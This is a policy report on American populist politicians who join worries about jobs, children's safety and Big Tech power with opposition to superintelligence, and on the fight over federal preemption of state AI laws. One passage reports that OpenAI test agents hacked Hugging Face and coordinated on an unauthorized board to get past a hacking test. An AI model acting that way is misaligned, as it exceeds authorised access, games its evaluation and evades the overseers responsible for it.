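# How American Populists Join Jobs, Children's Safety and Big Tech Power to Opposition to Superintelligence

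## Who these politicians are and what would count as a limit on frontier AI

On September 15, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Donald Trump, spoke one after the other on a Washington stage and called for more human control over artificial intelligence (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Both belong to a loose American political movement that opposes superintelligent AI and, often in the same speech, defends workers, children and local communities against large technology companies. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Representative Greg Casar of Texas are also prominent in it. The four share few other commitments. What their alliance can achieve depends on whether combining these causes makes binding limits on the most capable AI more likely or puts other aims ahead of them.

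### Terms

Superintelligence means AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most mental tasks, but legislators define it in their own ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of Sanders and Casar's 2026 bill, gives two alternative definitions. The first covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other, since the first concerns general ability and the second a particular danger.

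Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the category changes as the technology advances. A frontier limit is a binding rule that restricts the training, internal use or release of such models because of what they can do.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Political speech often blurs this with the separate complaint that the public cannot control the companies. In his statement announcing the bill, Sanders warned that technology companies are losing control of what they build, and he also objected that a few rich men decide what those companies build. The two problems need different remedies, because a company that answers fully to voters could still train a system that nobody can shut down.

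Most scholars of populism now start from a definition by the political scientist Cas Mudde. As Mudde (2021) restates it in *Populism in Europe*, populism is a "thin-centred" ideology that divides society into two homogeneous and hostile groups, the pure people and the corrupt elite, and holds that politics should express the people's general will. A "thin" ideology says little about what kind of society its adherents want, so they take that from a host ideology, such as socialism or nationalism. Mudde considers populism usually secondary to the host. A University of Oslo introduction to the concept describes how the host ideology influences which elite populists attack: nativist populists attack a cosmopolitan elite that favors outsiders, while socialist populists attack greedy capitalists.

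Technology executives and investors can fill both roles, which helps explain how a socialist and a nationalist came to share a target. Mudde's account also gives reason to doubt how far they agree, because politicians with a common enemy but different host ideologies may want incompatible laws. For example, Sanders wants a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wants to cut China off from American chips and technology.

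The label "populist" fits these politicians imperfectly. Mudde's definition separates the people from the elite on moral grounds, and wealth alone does not place anyone in the elite. A strict populist also denies that the elite has any legitimate role in politics. Sanders defines his opponents largely by their wealth, and he negotiates with them. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting* that he discussed public ownership of AI with OpenAI's chief executive.

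### The four politicians

Hawley is a Republican who has represented Missouri in the Senate since 2019. Trump carried the state three times. As Missouri's attorney general, Hawley opened investigations into Google and Facebook, and in 2021 he published the book *The Tyranny of Big Tech*. He has long argued that big technology companies harm children and undermine the independence of ordinary families.

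Sanders is an independent who sits with the Democrats. He has served in Congress since 1991, and his runs for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2016 and 2020 gave him a national following on the left. He first fought technology companies as employers, proposing in 2018 to tax Amazon and other large firms for the public benefits their low-paid workers received. He has since applied that framing to AI. In February 2026 he gave a talk at Stanford University titled "Who Controls the Future of AI: Oligarchs or the People?", according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

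Casar, a Democrat from Austin, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the organization of left-wing Democrats in the House of Representatives. He worked as a labor organizer and sat on the Austin city council before he entered Congress in 2023. In 2025 he co-sponsored a bill against companies' use of AI and personal data to set individual prices and wages.

Bannon holds no office. He ran the website Breitbart News, led Trump's 2016 campaign in its last months and served as White House chief strategist until August 2017. His daily program, *War Room*, has a large audience among nationalist Republicans. In 2017 he favored regulating Facebook and Google like public utilities, although he had earlier been an officer of Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that became notorious for exploiting Facebook users' data. A profile in Responsible Statecraft credits him with particular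 influence on the right's fear of AI. He has ranked AI among the "most dangerous technologies in the history of mankind".

### Three ways to join causes

In this report, "grievance issues" are present-day complaints about job loss, harm to children, electricity costs and the power of technology companies. Fear of superintelligence is mostly about the future. Politicians connect the two in three ways, and which way they choose affects what happens to the fear of superintelligence once bargaining begins.

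The simplest way to join these issues is to list the harms side by side. In March 2026 Bannon, progressives, labor unions and faith groups issued a joint declaration of principles. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) gives its five themes as human control of AI, the dispersal of power, the defense of human experience, personal freedom and agency, and corporate accountability. A list lets people sign for different reasons. But because the items are separate, a legislature could enact the part on corporate accountability and ignore the part on human control without contradicting anything in the document.

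A second way is to blame all the harms on companies that escape accountability. The political theorist McKean, explaining Ernesto Laclau's work, describes how a demand can become an "empty signifier", a symbol through which anyone can identify with the people as a whole. Such a symbol can unite a majority against a wealthy minority. "Big Tech" can work this way for a parent, a laid-off programmer and a homeowner with a rising electricity bill. Casar took this approach when he said that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck", as quoted in the September 3 announcement from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders said in the same announcement that humanity's future "cannot be left in the hands of a handful of Big Tech oligarchs".

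This argument explains why the same firms appear in every complaint, and it turns a technical worry into a familiar political one. But punishing these firms would not necessarily remove the danger. Higher taxes, a breakup or public ownership would change who profits from frontier AI and who directs it, without by themselves stopping anyone from training a more capable model.

Politicians can also make one demand a condition of another. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has established safety rules. Bannon, by contrast, would delay domestic limits. He told the Washington audience that the United States should "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party before it turned to rules at home. If the quarantine were never complete, it could postpone those rules indefinitely.

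### What raised the stakes in the summer of 2026

Until mid-2026 these politicians had to rely largely on forecasts when they argued about loss of control. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instruction) that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) summarizes an investigation by the research institute METR, which found that about 700 agents had attacked the company over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and files on an unauthorized board, looking for ways past a hacking test. According to Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

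On July 28 employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signers. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, endorsed the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and pointed out that the signers wanted only the means to slow down later and did not ask for a slowdown now.

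Jacob Coxon went further on September 7, when he resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In a post that drew more than 115 million views, he accused the AI companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly backed him (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He also said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, or making its aims reliably match human intentions. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned.

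Skeptics argue that talk of doom is hype for the industry and distracts from AI's effects on people now (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Coxon's case fits that theory poorly. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead it to do so. The probabilities were hardly new, since the typical respondent in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control. But now people working on the most advanced systems were giving such warnings under their own names, weeks after an incident that voters could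 understand.

Then, on the weekend before the Washington meeting, the chief executive of Anthropic asked for a slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to do much of the work of building its successors, a cycle known as recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up sharply since about the start of the summer. He also feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults as the one in July could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

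- outside evaluators embedded in each company, with access like an employee's, to which Anthropic committed itself at once
- common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, with government support where the law stands in the way
- coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance can be verified

He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability would be enough to reduce the risk greatly.

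President Trump called fears of human extinction a hoax, but the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI endorsed the essay. Their endorsements confirmed the populists' warnings but were awkward because they came from the men the populists blamed. It is harder to set the people against the companies when the companies ask for rules. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) describes two responses. Sanders welcomed the companies' pledges as "a start" and demanded that they slow down. Bannon accused the executives of trying to put the risk on the public and keep the gains.

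### Four tests

A politician can denounce superintelligence and still propose a rule that would not restrict it. Four tests help identify which measures would limit frontier AI. They apply to a measure's wording and what happened to it, regardless of what its sponsor says about it.

**Does the text bind frontier training or release?** Many AI rules bind neither. Hawley, for instance, has backed legislation to restrict the use of AI in fields such as medicine and banking, which could protect patients and customers while leaving developers free to train what they like. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, sets out principles for legislation. Risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators would produce information about a model, but they would become a limit only if a bad result obliged the company to hold the model back. The other two principles, a speed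 limit on recursive self-improvement and a pace for the frontier as a whole, would restrict development directly. The stage at which a rule applies also matters, because a company can use a model for its own research without releasing it.

Even laws written for frontier safety may not limit the pace of AI development. In September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws of this kind published a letter urging AI laboratories to agree among themselves on how fast to proceed (New York State Assembly, 2026). They wrote that such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Their appeal suggests that their own laws did not already limit the pace.

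Limits on frontier AI differ in what would end them. A pause can end on a set date, when an agency starts operating, when developers prove something about safety, or when Congress has settled an unrelated dispute. Anthropic's voluntary waiting period has a set end date. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The restriction then ends regardless of what the company has learned, and Anthropic can withdraw the promise. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, a critic of the AI race, considered the offer extremely small (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). End conditions matter for populist proposals too. A halt to construction that lasts only until electricity bills are brought down could end before anyone knows how to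 control the AI.

How a politician has joined the causes matters most in bargaining, because it affects which demands survive. If the demands are separate items on a list, negotiators can strike the limit on frontier AI and keep the rest. If the campaign blames the same companies for every harm, negotiators can offer a different penalty for those companies, such as a tax or a right to sue them. If one demand is a formal condition of another, it is harder to remove quietly, but opponents of either demand have a reason to block both. Evidence of which demands survived can be found in successive drafts and in what sponsors accepted in exchange for their votes.

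An announcement, an introduced bill, a committee vote, passage by one chamber and a law in force are very different achievements, but press coverage tends to blur the differences between them. Most legislation needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so winning sponsors from both parties is only what Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, calls a crucial first step. The House must also agree, and its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, said on the day of the Washington meeting that he opposed any moratorium on AI development. A president can act faster by executive order, but a successor can revoke it just as quickly.

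## The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

Federal preemption means that a national law or policy overrides state laws on the same subject. It matters for AI because the states have written most of the American rules. In 2025 alone, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), which Casar chairs. Congress has done far less. As of June 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of selected bills, showed one enacted law, a ban on publishing sexually exploitative images of people without their consent. If Congress set aside the states' AI laws and put nothing in their place, companies would face few AI rules.

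Republican leaders tried to preempt state AI laws in the summer of 2025. Populists on the left and right helped stop them, and within months California enacted the first American law on frontier AI.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, with a clause that would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models and automated decision systems. General laws, such as fraud statutes, would still have applied. LawAI, a legal research institute, later wrote that the moratorium would have replaced all other state AI laws "with essentially nothing".

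Supporters chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority. Senate rules exclude provisions with no real bearing on spending or revenue from such bills, so Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition of federal funding. His first version would have shut states that regulate AI out of a $42 billion broadband fund, according to Insurance Journal (2025). In late June he limited the condition to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, ruled that a narrower version could stay in the bill, News From The States reported. At least formally, a state could now keep its AI laws by giving up its share of the $500 million.

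The opponents had different reasons. Hawley argued that states should be free to try their own rules, and he offered to work with Democrats to strip the clause. Bannon attacked it on *War Room*. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who had voted for the House bill, admitted that she had not known it contained the clause and threatened to vote no if the bill came back with the clause still in it. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that a majority of Republican governors signed a protest letter led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary. Parents whose children had died from online harms also appealed to lawmakers. One of them, Megan Garcia of Florida, said the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". On the left, the American Civil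 Liberties Union warned in a statement circulated by Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee that the moratorium would weaken state protections against discrimination in housing, credit, education and employment.

Very little of this concerned superintelligence. Greene came closest when she objected to restricting the states for ten years without knowing what AI could do by then. Most of the others were defending laws about harms people were already suffering.

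### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's ELVIS Act, which guards recording artists against AI copies of their voices. Music is a major industry in Nashville. On Sunday, June 29, she and Cruz agreed on a new text that cut the term from ten years to five and exempted state laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, unfair or deceptive business practices, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. In a statement quoted by PYMNTS, Blackburn said she was pleased that Cruz had agreed to exempt laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals".

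The draft did not exempt frontier rules. It still barred laws aimed at AI models and decision-making systems, as News From The States noted. This was a drawback because New York's legislature had passed a frontier safety bill, the RAISE Act, earlier that month.

The deal failed because, to qualify for the exemption, a law also had to avoid placing an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Laws that make chatbot companies verify users' ages or block certain conversations with children deliberately burden those companies' AI. Companies could have sued over each such law, and judges would have had to decide how much burden was too much. LawAI expected significant litigation and concluded that the amendment probably failed to protect the laws its drafters meant to exempt. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) thought that states arguably could not enforce even laws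 like the ELVIS Act.

More than 130 organizations working on child safety and consumer protection objected that states would have to prove their laws did not impose the burden. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* reproduces their statement. Democrats on the committee added that the clause could affect thousands of pending lawsuits over social media companies' algorithms. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the compromise, crediting Blackburn with winning a shorter pause and specific exemptions.

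The deal lasted about a day. The new burden clause drew the sharpest criticism, Axios (2025) reported, and on Monday night Blackburn withdrew from it. She said the provision could let technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". Her conditions for supporting it, reported in MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*, were that Congress first pass the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy framework, neither of which is about frontier AI.

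Blackburn then joined Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, in an amendment to remove the whole moratorium. The Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1 shortly after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, July 1. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the moratorium, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Even Cruz voted to remove it. Three days later Trump signed the budget bill without the moratorium. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* records that the bill had passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50 and the House by 218 to 214.

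The 99-1 vote exaggerates how much senators cared about state regulation. Two days earlier, Cruz had been close to passing a five-year version, but he lost it when Blackburn withdrew her support. Once the clause was certain to fail, few senators had any reason to vote for it. Cantwell herself said the result would let both parties work on a federal framework, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Many of the 99 could therefore have supported preemption in another form.

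The episode is only partly reassuring for people worried about superintelligence. Blackburn was willing to give up state control over AI models in return for protections for children and artists. She backed out because those protections looked unreliable, and the groups that persuaded her were not demanding frontier rules. A cleaner exemption might have satisfied them. Frontier legislation survived because the moratorium was so broad that defending the ELVIS Act or a chatbot law meant defending everything else it covered.

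### What the states kept, and what they added

The vote left states free to keep and pass three kinds of law that address populist grievances but do not limit frontier AI. They could regulate how chatbots interact with children, as California did in October 2025 with a law on companion chatbots. They could protect people's voices and likenesses, as Tennessee had, and restrict how employers use AI, as Illinois does with a law against discriminatory uses in hiring.

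The most important laws on frontier developers came after the vote. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The larger companies must:

- publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it
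- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, including a summary of their risk assessments
- send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models

All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if someone faces imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employee whistleblowers. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from the larger developers.

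The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have set a frontier limit by prohibiting large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's. The amended act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

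Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's law sets a level of danger at which a company must stop. SB 53 comes closest because a company can be penalized for breaking a promise in its framework to withhold a dangerous model. But the company writes the framework and may revise it. New York dropped its one direct restriction on release before any federal law could preempt it.

### The defense bill and the executive order

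Supporters of preemption tried again in November. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told Punchbowl News on November 17 that Republicans were considering adding it to the annual defense bill, according to an article reproduced by The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group that campaigns against the large technology companies. Congress passes that bill every year, so legislators often attach provisions that would struggle to pass alone. Trump promoted the idea on social media on November 18, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025).

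The opponents made much the same arguments as before. Sacha Haworth, the Tech Oversight Project's director, said that nothing had changed since July except that "more people have been scammed and more kids are dead". The Progressive Caucus voted by a supermajority to oppose any such language, citing faulty facial recognition, deepfakes, and teenage suicides in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm. On November 26, opponents in the House sent both parties' congressional leaders a letter against reviving a "sweeping moratorium" (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). In early December, Scalise conceded that Republicans would have to put preemption in another bill, and the final defense bill did not preempt state AI laws.

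Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the order's two main provisions. The first directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The second made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the federal broadband money left over after they had paid for building their networks. This funding restriction was a smaller version of the threat Cruz had dropped in June.

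The order's exemptions apply only to the bill that Trump asked his advisers to draft for Congress. The bill would preempt conflicting state laws, but he told them not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, AI data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or state governments' own purchase and use of AI. The task force and the funding condition have no matching exception, so a state could still face a lawsuit over a child-safety law. The exemptions include children and data centers, the subjects on which Republican voters and governors had objected most loudly. The White House made no similar concession on frontier safety.

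An executive order cannot repeal a state law, as EPIC's president, Alan Butler, pointed out within days, so the administration has had to rely on lawsuits, money and persuasion. It also put political pressure on Republican allies in Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides state rules like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

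Colorado made the clearest retreat. Its 2024 act placed duties on the makers and users of AI systems that help make decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced the act with a weaker law based mainly on notice to consumers, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026. The lawsuits don't fully explain the change, since Colorado politicians had been trying to soften or delay the act almost from the start. But the act Colorado replaced protected workers and consumers, while California's law on frontier AI stayed in force.

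Elsewhere the order did not stop the states. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging*, found that six months after the order, legislators were increasingly passing targeted rules on children's chatbots, employers' use of AI and catastrophe prevention. They had mostly dropped broader bills, including ones that would have held developers responsible for biased systems.

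### From a bare ban to a trade

In 2026 supporters of preemption began to offer concessions. Blackburn released her own wide-ranging federal proposal, with protections for children, consumers and creators. On March 20 the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development but to let them keep their general powers to protect children and consumers. EPIC said the plan offered little protection.

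The first serious bargain over frontier AI came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had backed the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who favored more oversight. In June they circulated a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported an immediate backlash. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the preemption clause could have applied to three state laws on frontier developers. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labor groups all found reasons to oppose the draft. Public Citizen, a consumer group, made the populist case against it in *Obernolte-Trahan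 Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026), calling it a disaster that "Big Tech is celebrating".

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower preemption bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with four cosponsors from both parties, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would bar states, with no expiry date, from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315, as the bill's targets.

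The bill expressly preserves state laws that protect minors, without the burden test that the Blackburn–Cruz text attached to them. This fixes the flaw that turned child-safety groups against the 2025 compromise. The table compares the two texts, and its Blackburn–Cruz column applies to states that took the federal money.

| Subject of state law | Example | Blackburn–Cruz text, June 2025 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
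|---|---|---|---|
| Children's safety | California's companion chatbot law | Exempt if it caused no "undue or disproportionate burden" | Expressly preserved |
| Voice and likeness | Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Exempt on the same condition | Outside the barred subjects |
| Employment | Illinois's law on AI in hiring | At risk if it regulated AI decision systems | Outside the barred subjects |
| Frontier developers | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Barred for five years | Barred on disclosure, audits and incident reports |

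Unlike in 2025, the states' frontier rules would give way to stronger federal ones. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside assessors with access to their staff, records and systems. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a term that includes a model's escape from its developer's control. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) sets fines of up to $10 million a day for defying such an order, and up to ten years in prison for doing so willfully.

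This would be a real frontier limit, which neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act contains, but a modest one. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most and a final order after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding of danger. The power deals with emergencies involving particular models and would not slow frontier development as a whole. No federal official, including the president, could use any other power to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophe. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials could raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

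### One standard or many

The sponsors first argue that state laws burden companies. A developer releases the same model in every state, and fifty sets of reporting rules could cost a good deal without making the model any safer. In his office's announcement, Obernolte promises "clear rules of the road". Another argument for federal rules is safety, since a federal department can draw on classified information about weapons and has national reach, and Congress can give it the power to halt a model everywhere at once. For this reason, some people who want strict rules accept preemption in exchange for strong enough federal rules. LawAI thought the June draft should not pass, but it described a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers as "an excellent first step".

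Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, answered that the June draft would turn the states' minimum into "a federal ceiling". His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to back away, Roll Call reported. He also argues that states have acted repeatedly while Congress stalled, and that a national rule written in 2026 could become obsolete long before Congress agreed to revise it. Since July 2025, California and New York have both enacted frontier laws while Congress has enacted none, which supports his first point.

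The strength of his objection depends on what Congress offers in exchange for preemption. It was nearly decisive against the 2025 moratorium, because the states would have given up their laws for nothing. It is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, since the state laws at stake mostly require companies to disclose information, and the federal bill would require that too and add a power to stop the companies. The bill may also leave room for tougher state action. A state ban on releasing dangerous models, like the one New York dropped, does not obviously fall under disclosure, audits or incident reports, the areas the bill would preempt, though the courts would probably have to decide.

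In September, Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a similar exchange in the Senate. Their bill would require frontier developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. It would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's (2026) *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, which drew on Reuters reporting. The negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about how much power the government should hold. Cruz had earlier canceled a committee session on AI legislation to concentrate on child safety, which shows that the two causes can compete for a committee's time even when the same politicians support both.

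Trahan moved further toward the opponents on November 19, when she called for "floor preemption", in which federal law would replace weaker state laws and leave stronger ones standing. This would answer Carson's objection almost completely, but it would also give up much of the uniformity that persuaded Obernolte and the industry to negotiate. Broadband Breakfast also raised the practical difficulty of deciding which state laws are "more protective". An audit or incident-reporting rule can be stricter than federal law in one respect and looser in another.

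As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no general preemption of state AI laws. SB 53 is in force, and the RAISE Act takes effect in a few weeks. The executive order threatening states with lawsuits and lost funds still stands. The FRONTIER Act will expire with the current Congress in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing after the change of power but thinks a federal standard could follow.

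## Josh Hawley's bills on AI testing, chatbots and jobs

Two months after the Senate rejected the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1, Josh Hawley urged an audience of nationalist conservatives to make sure that the "bad idea stays dead". He also began to propose federal rules, and has since sponsored or co-sponsored bills to test frontier AI, keep AI companions away from children, make companies report layoffs caused by AI, and let injured people sue AI developers. He defends all four with the same argument about work, family and power. Only the testing bill deals with superintelligence. It would collect a great deal of information about dangerous models but would not give any official the power to keep them off the market.

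### Work, family and rule by technology companies

Hawley set out the argument on September 4, 2025, at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. He began with Gilgamesh, the king of Mesopotamian legend who finds a plant that restores youth and loses it to a serpent. He compared the king to technology executives who hope AI will free people from their bodies and from death. This hope is part of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Hawley traced it to Julian Huxley, a eugenicist who wrote in the 1950s that humanity would soon direct its own evolution. Hawley argued that anyone who wants to surpass ordinary human life must look down on the people who live it, such as farmers and construction workers who work with their bodies.

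His second charge was that the technology industry takes power from the public. He said smartphones and social media had already moved information and money "from us to them", and AI would do the same with work. He cited an executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. He also said self-driving vehicles would put the country's 3.5 million truckers out of work almost instantly, though he gave no evidence for that speed.

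Hawley thinks people who lose their jobs lose more than their wages. He uses the Puritan word "vocation" for work that supports a family and gives a person independence, and he says a man who cannot find such work is not free. For this reason he rejects a universal basic income, the regular payment to everyone that some technology executives propose as an answer to automation. In *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, Hawley (2026) says that paying a man to do nothing deepens his problem. By the same reasoning, he treats layoffs and children's chatbots as one subject, since he thinks both weaken families and make them dependent on large companies.

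In June 2026 Hawley grounded the argument in religious history in *The American Covenant's Answer to AI* (Hawley, 2026), an essay for the religious magazine First Things. He traced the nation to a covenant that Puritan settlers swore aboard the ship Arbella in 1630. Their leader, John Winthrop, distinguished the liberty to do what is good from the license of the strong to oppress the weak. Against Republicans who credit the free market alone, Hawley argued that Americans had often shaped their economy by Winthrop's kind of liberty. He called AI "only the proving ground" for this older moral question. That month he told a gala of American Compass, a conservative think tank, that Republicans must choose between being "the party of the boardroom" and "the party of the covenant", according to *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (2026), a release from his office.

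Hawley's favorite example of self-government comes from Festus, a Missouri city of about 14,000 people. At a public meeting, hundreds of residents questioned a plan for a $6 billion data center, but the city council approved it. A few weeks later, voters removed every council member up for reelection.

Hawley does not reject AI as such. In his First Things essay, which Stonestreet and Padgett quote in *Josh Hawley, AI, and the Public Good*, he describes a powerful tool that "can serve liberty or license". In his op-ed, he likewise calls AI a tool that can be used for good or ill, and asks readers to be neither for nor against it.

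Hawley's view of AI as a tool fits chatbots and layoffs better than it fits superintelligence. If AI is a tool, the main political question is who controls it, and he thinks citizens should, instead of executives. People who fear loss of control doubt that anyone would control a superintelligence. The op-ed's passage on safety is entirely about children, and in it he calls the child's bedroom the most dangerous frontier of AI. In the 2025 speech, he described superintelligence as an ambition of the rich, part of their dream of living forever "in the cloud", and did not suggest that it might escape its makers' control.

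In the speech, Hawley also called for rules that went well beyond any of his four bills. He said that most jobs should be reserved for humans, and that only humans should drive cars and trucks, make contracts, advise on critical medical treatments or act as legal agents. He wanted people to have property rights in their data and Congress to repeal Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. He asked for much less on frontier AI, saying that the government should inspect these systems to better understand what the companies plan to build.

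### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would set up that inspection. Hawley introduced it on September 29, 2025, with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. The bill addresses superintelligence more directly than Hawley did in public at the time.

The bill covers any system that a developer trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as California's SB 53. "Developer" includes anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use. The bill would not cover an equally capable model trained below that threshold. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition of covered systems, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

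Every covered developer would have to take part in an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program, which the Energy Department would have 90 days to establish. Developers would also have to hand over whatever the department asked for in order to run the program. The bill gives these examples:

- the system's underlying code
- the data used to train it
- its weights, the numerical settings that a model acquires in training and that anyone needs in order to run a copy
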